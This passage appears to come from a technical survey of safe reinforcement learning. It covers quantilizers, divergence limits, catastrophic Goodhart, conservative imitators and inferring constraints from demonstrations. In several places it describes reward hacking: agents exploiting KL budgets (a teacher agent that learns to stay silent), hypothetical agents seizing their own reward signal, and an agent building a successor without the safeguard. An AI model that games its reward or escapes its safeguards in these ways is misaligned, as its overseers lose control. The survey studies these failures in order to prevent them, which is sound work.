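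An agent that could divide its time among the states at will would simply be a quantilizer over states. In an MDP it has to pass through some states to reach others, so it cannot always take the best fraction. A second example shows why it may still have to choose at random. A warehouse robot starts every trip at the same door and returns through one of three equally long aisles. Always taking aisle A would earn 10 per step on average, always taking B would earn 8, and always taking C nothing. The base policy takes A on 10% of trips, B on 10% and C on 80%. With η = 1, the guarantees are as follows:

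| Policy | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always B | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| A and B equally often, at random | 9 | 5 | 4 |

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but here every such policy does worse than the random mixture.

Under geometric discounting (the weights γᵗ), the agent can ignore both its history and the time without losing the guarantee. For any quantilal policy, there is a *stationary* policy, one that depends only on the current state, that chooses each action in each state as often as the original does there, averaged over discounted time. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, and the guarantee depends only on occupancy.

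Kosoy also proved that a computer can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An earlier method approximated the policy to any desired accuracy, and the later one finds it exactly if all the inputs are rational numbers. The unknowns are φ(s, a), the share of time spent taking action a in state s, and the guarantee V. The computer makes V as large as possible subject to these conditions:

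- For every state s′, Σₐ φ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s, a), where start(s′) is the chance of beginning in s′ and T gives the transition probabilities.
- For every state s that the base policy visits, V ≤ Σ R(s′) φ(s′, a) − η Σₐ φ(s, a)/μ_base(s), where the first sum covers all states s′ and actions a.
- No φ(s, a) is negative, and φ(s, a) is zero in states that the base policy never visits.

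The first condition makes the time spent in each state match the flow into it. The second includes one inequality for each place where an opponent could concentrate the penalty. Both conditions are linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. Dividing φ(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s then gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

This calculation needs the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent usually has to discover. Even in polynomial time, it is also impractical if the number of states is enormous. In the share-trading example, the ratio would keep the agent away from the harmful program, because the base policy would almost never produce it. But the state would have to record the contents of the file, and a million-bit file has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

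Discounting weakens the guarantee for late events. With γ = 0.99, the thousandth step has about 0.00004 times the weight of the first. An agent could spend all its time from then on in a state that the base policy seldom visits, and the state's discounted share of the agent's time would increase only slightly.

### What each limit controls

The largest ratio is a strict measure of how far a policy departs from the base policy, because one unusual state can determine it. Researchers more often use averages, which are easier to optimise but control fewer kinds of cost.

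The *chi-squared divergence* averages the squared differences between two occupancy measures, relative to the base policy's:

χ² = Σₛ (μ_π(s) − μ_base(s))² / μ_base(s)

To see what it controls, let c be a cost with mean m and standard deviation σ under the base policy. The agent's expected cost exceeds m by Σ (μ_π − μ_base)(c − m). Write each term as the product of (μ_π − μ_base)/√μ_base and √μ_base (c − m). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a sum of products is at most the product of the root sums of squares, then gives

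E_π[c] ≤ m + σ √χ²

This limit is useful for any cost whose variance under the base policy is finite. In the vase example, raising the probability of the state from 1% to 5% gives χ² ≈ 0.16. A cost of 100 in that state has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 9.95 under the base policy. The formula then gives 1 + 9.95 × 0.402 = 5, which is exactly the agent's expected cost.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio over the agent's own behaviour:

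KL = Σₛ μ_π(s) log[μ_π(s)/μ_base(s)]

A standard inequality gives, for any positive t,

E_π[c] ≤ (KL + log E_base[eᵗᶜ]) / t

The exponential makes this a strong requirement, because the right side is finite only if the probability of a very high cost under the base policy falls at least exponentially as the cost rises.

The difference matters most for rare disasters. Take three limits that each just allow the agent to go from 1% to 5% in the vase example, and apply them to a state that the base policy visits a millionth of the time:

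| Limit | Costs for which it gives a finite bound | Most time allowed in the rare state |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio at most 5 | Any non-negative cost with a finite base average | 5 millionths |
| χ² at most 0.16 | Costs with finite variance | About 400 millionths |
| KL at most 0.041 | Costs with thin enough tails | About 5,400 millionths |

A designer who worries about catastrophes has reason to prefer a limit on the largest ratio, although the agent may lose more reward under it. Chi-squared and KL limits suit harms that are common enough to matter on average and not too extreme.

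### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly a KL limit can fail. They call a random quantity X *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive t, eᵗˣ Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, so the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high means and KL divergences from the original arbitrarily close to zero.

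The proof makes extreme values slightly more likely by raising the probability of exceeding a threshold t to b/t, for some constant b. This adds at least about b to the mean, since each such value is larger than t. The KL divergence is roughly (b/t) log[(b/t)/Pr(X > t)]. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 adds about 15 to the mean, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of exceeding a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. A chi-squared limit would rule out both changes, since χ² is about 100,000 for the first and 100 million for the second. But with a tail of 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the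 same method can raise the mean while keeping χ² small.

If X is a hidden cost, an agent that is almost identical to the base policy by KL divergence may do unlimited expected harm. Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in X as the error in a proxy reward. They extend the theorem to language models that write a response one word fragment at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If errors make the reward heavy-tailed while the true utility has thin tails, some policies with a KL divergence near zero have enormous proxy reward but no more true utility than the base model. This failure is called "catastrophic Goodhart", although the agent need not do worse than the base model.

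Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does, with the threshold rising as q shrinks. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the selected outcomes returns to the base average as the threshold rises, because almost all of them passed due to a large error. Taylor's bound on cost still holds for each q, but as q shrinks, the designer accepts more risk while the benefit disappears.

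Thin-tailed errors cause less trouble. If the error and the true utility are independent and both have thin tails, and the true utility has no upper limit, the agent's true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This result can fail without independence, even if the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. In one counterexample, the true utility follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy has errors only when the true utility is between −1 and 1. Almost all of the very highest proxy scores come from that range, so strong selection cannot push the average true utility much above 1.

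The theorem about KL limits proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow when an agent is trained with a fixed KL penalty. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs that predict how people would rate a response. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a language model roughly followed a bell curve, but its results on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A thin-tailed reward is also evidence of thin-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

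A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the proxy reward, but the cap may introduce a new error. For example, profits from share trading are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared limits and correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a chi-squared limit to guarantee true reward instead of only bounding cost. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave like human drivers. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic on the highway move freely.

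Let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For any agent that stays within the states and actions the base policy uses, the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) [ G − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where χ² now compares the time spent in each combination of state and action. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the agent can raise its average by no more than √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

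With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If G is only 0.5, the bound is slightly negative, so the agent may have done harm. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a small problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the method cannot always certify an improvement.

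Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case under the same assumption:

r G − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²)

The true reward consists of a part that the proxy predicts and a part uncorrelated with it. When an agent favours high-scoring states, some of its divergence is in the proxy's direction, and only the rest can cause losses in the uncorrelated part. This is why G² is subtracted. In the example with G = 0.8, the guarantee rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

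Both bounds depend on r, and rare harms make r hard to measure. Suppose the true reward is the proxy minus a cost of 1,000 that the base policy incurs once in a million steps, independently of the proxy. The cost then has a variance of about 1, and if the proxy does too, r is about 0.71. But a sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of including no such event. The two rewards then look perfectly correlated, and the designer sets no limit. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r. In their experiments, they trained agents with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

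Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the limit should apply to occupancy, whereas developers of language models usually apply it to action probabilities. Small changes in action probabilities can compound. Suppose a robot reaches a storeroom only by taking an unusual turn at three junctions in a row. If the base policy takes each turn 10% of the time, it gets there on 0.1% of trips. An agent that takes each turn 50% of the time gets there on 12.5% of trips, which is 125 times as often, although each turn is only five times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any preset penalty on differences in action probabilities, there is an environment where the penalised objective improves while the true reward falls below the base policy's. The two kinds of limit are equivalent when a language model gives a single response, because the whole response counts as one action, but they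 differ for agents that take many steps.

In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin, and a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With no limit, the true reward was −599,000. The best limits on actions raised it to about −73,000, no better than the base policy's −72,600. A chi-squared limit on states and actions raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward. In a simulated pandemic, a KL limit on states did slightly better than chi-squared. The researchers chose the strength of every penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer who didn't know that reward could not do.

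The theorem also requires the agent to stay out of states the base policy never visits. Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly in a large environment, so both groups train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and estimate the ratio from its output. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the original procedure still entered states the base policy never visited, because the discriminator had too little training. More training greatly reduced this. Their theorem bounds the average error of the estimated ratio by a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, plus an error that remains if the network cannot represent the ratio well. Halving the first term takes 16 times as much data. In two of their simulations, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar behaviour under any policy, and the researchers could not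 tell whether there was none or the discriminator had failed to detect it.

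## Proofs when the trusted behaviour is itself learned

The bounds so far compare the agent with a base policy whose probabilities the designer knows. In practice, the designer has to estimate these probabilities from a limited record of what people did, and such a record gives poor estimates of rare harms.

### A thousand harmless demonstrations

Suppose household members carry boxes across the room 1,000 times and nothing goes wrong. If each trip independently has a probability p of causing a particular harm, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) sets this chance to 5% and solves for p, which gives about 3/n for n clean trials, or 0.3% here. The true probability may be zero, but 1,000 clean trips aren't enough to rule out probabilities below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

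If the harm costs a million, the average base cost could be about 3,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to 30,000. To keep the agent's expected cost within a budget B, the designer needs roughly

n ≈ 3C / (qB)

clean demonstrations, where C is the cost of the harm. With C at a million, q = 0.1 and a budget of 1, that is 30 million trips. If C has no ceiling, no record is long enough.

The 0.3% figure also applies only to a harm the designer fixed in advance, whereas Taylor's constraint covers every cost function at once. If people choose among a million equally likely routes, then after 1,000 recorded trips at least 99.9% of the probability is still on unrecorded routes, all of which could be harmful.

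A quantilizer can avoid estimating probabilities by picking at random from the best tenth of the recorded trips (q = 0.1). It repeats any one of the n trips with probability at most 1/(qn), so its expected cost, averaged over all the records people might have produced, is at most 1/q times the true base cost. If every recorded trip was harmless, repeating one is also harmless, provided that nothing in the room has changed. However, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. The agent therefore needs a model that predicts what people would do in situations they have not yet faced.

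The designer must therefore assume three things that a clean record doesn't establish: that the cost has an upper bound, that people could have recognised the harm if it had occurred, and that human behaviour is regular enough for a model to extend it to new situations.

### A predictor that cannot rule things out

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the base policy is a *Bayesian imitator*, an ideally careful predictor. The imitator starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. In the theorem, the candidates are all the computer programs that output probabilities, and a program of n bits starts with a weight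 of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simple explanations.

Such a predictor incurs a large loss for giving too little probability to something people do, but only a small loss for giving a little probability to something they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it 1%. The KL divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

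An optimiser can exploit this leftover probability when something new happens. Let E be a simple event that has never occurred, such as the arrival of 1 January 2030. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions, and extend it so that it makes the same predictions until E and pursues the proxy reward afterwards. The extension takes Δ bits, which describe E, the proxy reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant.
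2. Until E happens, the original and the extended program make identical predictions. No number of demonstrations can change their relative weight, so the extended program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. When E happens, the extended programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimiser gives it.
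4. The optimiser's KL divergence from the imitator is then at most Δ bits for the rest of its life.

If Δ were 20, the agent could switch to pursuing the proxy almost maximally while using only about 14 *nats* of divergence (nats are units based on natural logarithms). It could also imitate people perfectly until E and save its whole budget for the switch. Δ is hard to estimate in practice because the formula multiplies the target level of reward by the probability that the imitator assigned to the entire history.

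The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. As the record gets longer, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new event has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because some very late moments have very short descriptions, and reaching one of them is itself a new event.

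The theorem shows that policies with near-maximal proxy reward are close to the imitator, but not that they do harm. To conclude that they do, Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent can get near-maximal reward only by dangerous means, such as taking control of its own reward signal, and that it is capable enough to find them. The theorem's proxy reward lies between 0 and 1, so this failure does not require the heavy tails that caused the earlier failure of KL limits.

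The 1/q bound for a quantilizer over whole plans still holds, but only relative to the imitator, which may give some probability to a harmful plan that people would never follow. A limit on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, is weaker than a KL limit. With a limit of 1%, an agent could carry out a disastrous plan 1% of the time even if the imitator were perfect.

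### A silent teacher

To look for the effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a student in a written conversation and trained an agent built on the same model to play the teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive another model judged it to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments), and the agent could diverge from Mixtral's own predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

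The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty exchanges are also short, so many fit into one conversation. The agents used much of their budgets on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

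Another language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less optimisation:

| Pair compared | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

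A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt a behaviour that the model of people shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, and infer that the agent had moved further from people than from the model of people. This inference rests on their judgement about Mixtral's training data, which they did not measure. They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Silences were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a small divergence per token is little reassurance over a long conversation.

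The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, unrepresentative behaviour for a small one-off penalty. It does not test whether dangerous, reward-maximising strategies are also simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The results come from six agents; the researchers discarded a seventh because it had earned too little reward. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a related danger for quantilizers: the more unlikely the samples an agent draws from a language model, the greater the chance that a sample is non-human, such as the model playing a deceptive AI.

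### Permitting only what people might do

The proposed remedy is a different kind of imitator, from the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks the candidate models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

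Suppose two candidates remain for the household. One assigns 60% to the long route, 40% to squeezing past the vase and 0% to walking through it. The other assigns 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator takes the long route with probability 50%, squeezes past with probability 30%, never walks through the vase, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the candidates the imitator keeps, the imitator's probability for an action, ν(a), is never higher than the demonstrator's, base(a). An agent that obeys P(a) ≤ ν(a)/q therefore also obeys P(a) ≤ base(a)/q, which is Taylor's cap with real people as the base distribution. Likewise, any KL limit relative to ν is at least as strict as the same limit relative to people. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

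The true demonstrator remains among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. To use this bound, the designer must guess w well enough to choose α. The candidates must also include the person's exact behaviour, but no program will match a person exactly.

In a simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's three demanding clients, with 531,441 candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left. The theorem about requests gives a far weaker guarantee. It bounds the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities, and if all the candidates start with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Any finite bound means that requests eventually become rare, but this one is large enough to allow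 a request at every step of any real deployment. A companion theorem limits events that the demonstrator would rarely cause, but its bound contains the same enormous constant. The guarantee is useful mainly for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because the imitator never causes them either while the true model is among those it keeps.

Exact calculation is also intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models could replace the kept candidates, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the set covers every plausible candidate.

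In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Someone suggested in reply that if past rewards are a guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. But people can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, so rewards can be a guide even when past behaviour is not.

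### Golden Handcuffs

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that is pessimistic about the world instead of about its demonstrators. It plans for the worst among its most probable models of the world and defers to a trusted *mentor* when the mentor seems likely to do better. With high probability, the agent is never the first to cause an event of the kinds the guarantee covers.

Golden Handcuffs, a design from April 2026, gets similar caution from ordinary Bayesian averaging. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also gives some probability to worlds where the reward falls to −L and stays there, for some large L. It has never seen such a loss. When something new happens, however, it can't rule out that this event sets off the loss, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator could not rule out a change in people's behaviour. If it gives this possibility a probability x, its predicted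 value (a discounted average of future rewards) is at most

(1 − x) − Lx = 1 − (L + 1)x

A mentor takes control whenever the predicted value of the best plan is −1 or less. With L at about a million, a probability of two in a million is enough to trigger this.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. For some constant C, if

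L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own optimising policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. The designer does not have to know what E is, but each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required. The mentors must never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over halfway through a plan that another policy began.

This protection depends on precedent, not frequency. The optimising policy can cause E for the n-th time only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds L × 2^(−K(E) − C). If mentors occasionally break a vase, the precedents eventually pass this threshold, and the theorem no longer limits how often the agent breaks vases. The theorem is therefore better suited to catastrophes that mentors never cause than to ordinary accidents, for which a quantilizer's fixed-multiple bound is more useful.

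The performance theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. The shortfall at each step is the amount by which the agent's expected future reward falls below the mentor's. Over T steps, the expected sum of squared shortfalls grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The agent learns from mentors by handing them control at random, and the comparison covers only mentors with some minimum chance of being selected. The theorem also requires that the real world never produces a negative reward and that the agent gives the true environment some initial weight.

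These handovers take up a lot of the mentors' time. At step t, a handover begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, around the millionth step, a handover begins about once in every 100 steps under the agent's control and lasts 230 steps, so mentors still act most of the time. Around the trillionth step, they act between 4% and 5% of the time.

Safety takeovers are additional, and their expected number is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the true environment. Even if that environment took only 100 bits to describe, the limit would be about seven billion when L is one million. The limit is proportional to L, though the actual number of takeovers could be much smaller.

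The agent averages over all possible programs, so no computer can run it exactly. Restricting it to events that a program can recognise quickly makes it computable but very slow. The agent is just as cautious about beneficial events, so it may be unable to achieve a result that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the safeguard, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

### How often an agent must ask

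Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the agent's *total* excess risk over the mentor to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas the usual requirement in learning theory is only that the average does.

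Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can meet this demand while asking for help in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero over time. Their result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent asks for help when its current state is unlike any in which it has already received relevant help, and otherwise acts on what it has learned.

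## What demonstrations can prove about a cost

A bound that holds for every possible cost function keeps an agent close to what people already do. The alternative is to estimate the cost function, and the most studied evidence for this is demonstrations by someone who knew the limits and stayed within them.

Inferring a limit from demonstrations reverses the constrained MDP problem. The designer has the reward, the environment and a record of good behaviour, and looks for a cost and a budget that would make this behaviour the best available. Liu and colleagues call the field inverse constrained reinforcement learning and describe its task as inferring the limits that experts implicitly obey.

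### The path nobody took

The basic inference appears in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018). Suppose the demonstrator always takes the path with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit. Then any path that the demonstrator could physically have taken for more reward must break the limit somewhere.

In a simple example, a room has eight squares in two rows, with A1 to D1 along the bottom and A2 to D2 along the top. A person carries a box from A1 to D1, moving one square at a time and losing a point for each step. The direct path along the bottom row takes three steps, but the person goes up to A2, along the top row to D2 and down to D1, which takes five.

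Before this trip, any of 2⁸ = 256 sets of squares could have been off limits. The person stood on six of the squares, so those are permitted, and only four possible sets remain: B1 alone, C1 alone, both, or neither. The person also declined a shorter path through B1 and C1, so at least one of them must be off limits, but this trip is not enough to tell which. If somebody later starts a trip from C1, then C1 is permitted and B1 must be off limits.

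The inference doesn't require anyone to name the harm or record an accident. B1 might hold a vase or a loose floorboard, and the inference would be the same as long as the robot's model distinguishes B1 from its neighbours. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also aims to learn without recorded accidents, in its case collision limits for a simulated quadcopter and a simulated swimmer.

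Chou and colleagues measured how much can be learned from the paths that demonstrators did not take, using a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. There were 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden squares. The squares visited in four demonstrations narrowed these to 256, and adding the better paths that the demonstrators had declined narrowed them to three. Those three differed only in two squares, which could not be told apart in any task because no better path crossed only one of them.

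A long untaken path shows only that something along it is off limits, so Chou and colleagues also look for better paths that differ from the demonstration over a short stretch. If such a path includes only one new square, that square must be off limits. They count a square as proven unsafe only if every remaining set includes it. After the first trip across the eight-square room, neither B1 nor C1 qualifies. This is a cautious standard of proof, but a robot that avoided only proven squares could still walk into the vase. To be safe, it would have to avoid every square that *any* remaining set includes.

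### How surprising a detour is

Real people do not always take the best path. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a *maximum-entropy* model, in which a path becomes exponentially more likely the more it earns. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, a permitted path ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

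P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

and a path that enters C has probability zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better paths. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect optimiser.

The likelihood of N independent demonstrations is

exp(βR(ξ₁)) × … × exp(βR(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

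as long as none of them enters C. The top line does not depend on C, so the most likely C is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrators did. In other words, it removes as much as it can of the behaviour that the model would have expected but nobody showed.

The eight-square room has eight routes from A1 to D1 that never revisit a square: one of three steps, six of five steps and one of seven. With β = 1, the demonstrated detour has the following probabilities:

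| Squares off limits | Routes left | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7% |
| B1 only | 2 | 50% |
| C1 only | 2 | 50% |
| B1 and C1 | 1 | 100% |

A 7% chance is low enough to suggest a limit, but one such trip no longer proves it. The table also shows that the method can forbid more than it needs to. Forbidding both squares fits best, although forbidding either one would explain the detour. Adding to C something that nobody did can never lower the likelihood, so an unrestricted search ends up forbidding everything outside the demonstrations.

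Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment:

1. For each candidate, calculate the probability that a path drawn from the current model would include it.
2. Set aside the candidates that appear in any demonstration, and forbid the most probable of the rest.
3. Update the model and repeat, stopping when a new constraint reduces the KL divergence between the demonstrated paths and the model's by less than a chosen threshold.

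Choosing the best combination of constraints is computationally intractable in general. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i steps, their greedy procedure has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints could remove. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%.

The number of squares the procedure forbids depends on the threshold. In the eight-square room, forbidding the first square reduces the divergence from 2.60 to 0.69, and forbidding the second reduces it to zero. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry settled on, the procedure would forbid both squares. With a threshold of 1, it would stop after one, and the choice between B1 and C1 would be arbitrary.

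The formula for P is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. Otherwise, it treats lucky outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments with chance events. The extended method also estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates.

### Training, comparing and raising the cost

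A robot with many joints has too many possible states to test one by one. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020), a neural network takes over the work of the list. For each state and action it produces a number ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted and 0 means forbidden, and the cost is 1 − ζ(s, a). Training alternates between the agent and the cost:

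1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a very small budget.
2. Record paths from this policy and compare them with the expert's.
3. Adjust the network to raise ζ along the expert's paths and lower it along the agent's, then return to the first step.

The adjustment follows the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the network's parameters θ:

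average over expert paths of ∇ log ζ(ξ) − average over agent paths of ∇ log ζ(ξ)

where ζ(ξ) is the product of the ζ values along a path. Where the agent and the expert behave alike, the two averages cancel. The cost therefore rises only where the agent goes more often than the expert. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network explains the demonstrations with as few prohibitions as possible.

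Anwar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it, and the simulator doesn't include the lion. In the first round, the agent takes the lower bridge while the expert's recorded path uses the upper one, so the method raises the cost of the lower bridge. Once that cost is high enough, the agent switches to the upper bridge. The agent doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities because it practises in the simulator. The method still relies on the maximum-entropy formula for environments without chance events, and it infers only hard limits.

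### Limits that hold on average

Under the budget of 2.5 in the room with the vase, the best policy took the short route on a quarter of trips. A method that searches for hard limits would see people walk through the vase and conclude that walking there is allowed. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead look for a cost that the expert keeps within a budget on average. They begin with an empty list of policies and alternate between two steps:

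- Find the policy with the highest reward that stays within the budget under the current cost, and add it to the list.
- Choose a new cost that makes the cheapest policy on the list as expensive as possible, while the expert's average cost stays within the budget.

Each round rules out the latest policy unless it behaves like the expert. Gaurav and colleagues prove that if only one policy earns the expert's reward, the process ends with a policy that produces the same paths as the expert's. The theorem guarantees only matching behaviour, so the learned cost may also rule out harmless alternatives. In practice, they raise the average cost of the listed policies instead of the lowest cost among them. This is easier to calculate, but the proof no longer applies.

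*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) instead treats a soft limit as a penalty that makes costly paths less likely in the maximum-entropy model. Whether the limit is a penalty or a budget affects what an agent will do later. With β = 1, a person with a penalty of 7.1 for breaking the vase takes the short route on a quarter of trips, so their record looks the same as it would with a budget. If the short route saves ten points instead of six, the person with the penalty takes it on about 95% of trips, while the person with the budget still takes it on 25%.

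### What the record leaves open

Even a perfect record of an expert's behaviour usually fits many costs. The simplest example is a change of scale. Gaurav and colleagues point out that multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent limit, so a cost of 10 for a vase with a budget of 2.5 is the same as a cost of 100 with a budget of 25. In the penalised reward r − λc, doubling c and halving λ also changes nothing. Demonstrations can therefore show how bad one event is compared with another, but an inferred cost of 10 can't be interpreted without its budget. Demonstrations can also fail to show which step of a path carries the cost. If everyone who steps onto the vase's square has to step off again, a cost for stepping on gives each trip the same total as an equal cost for stepping off, ignoring discounting.

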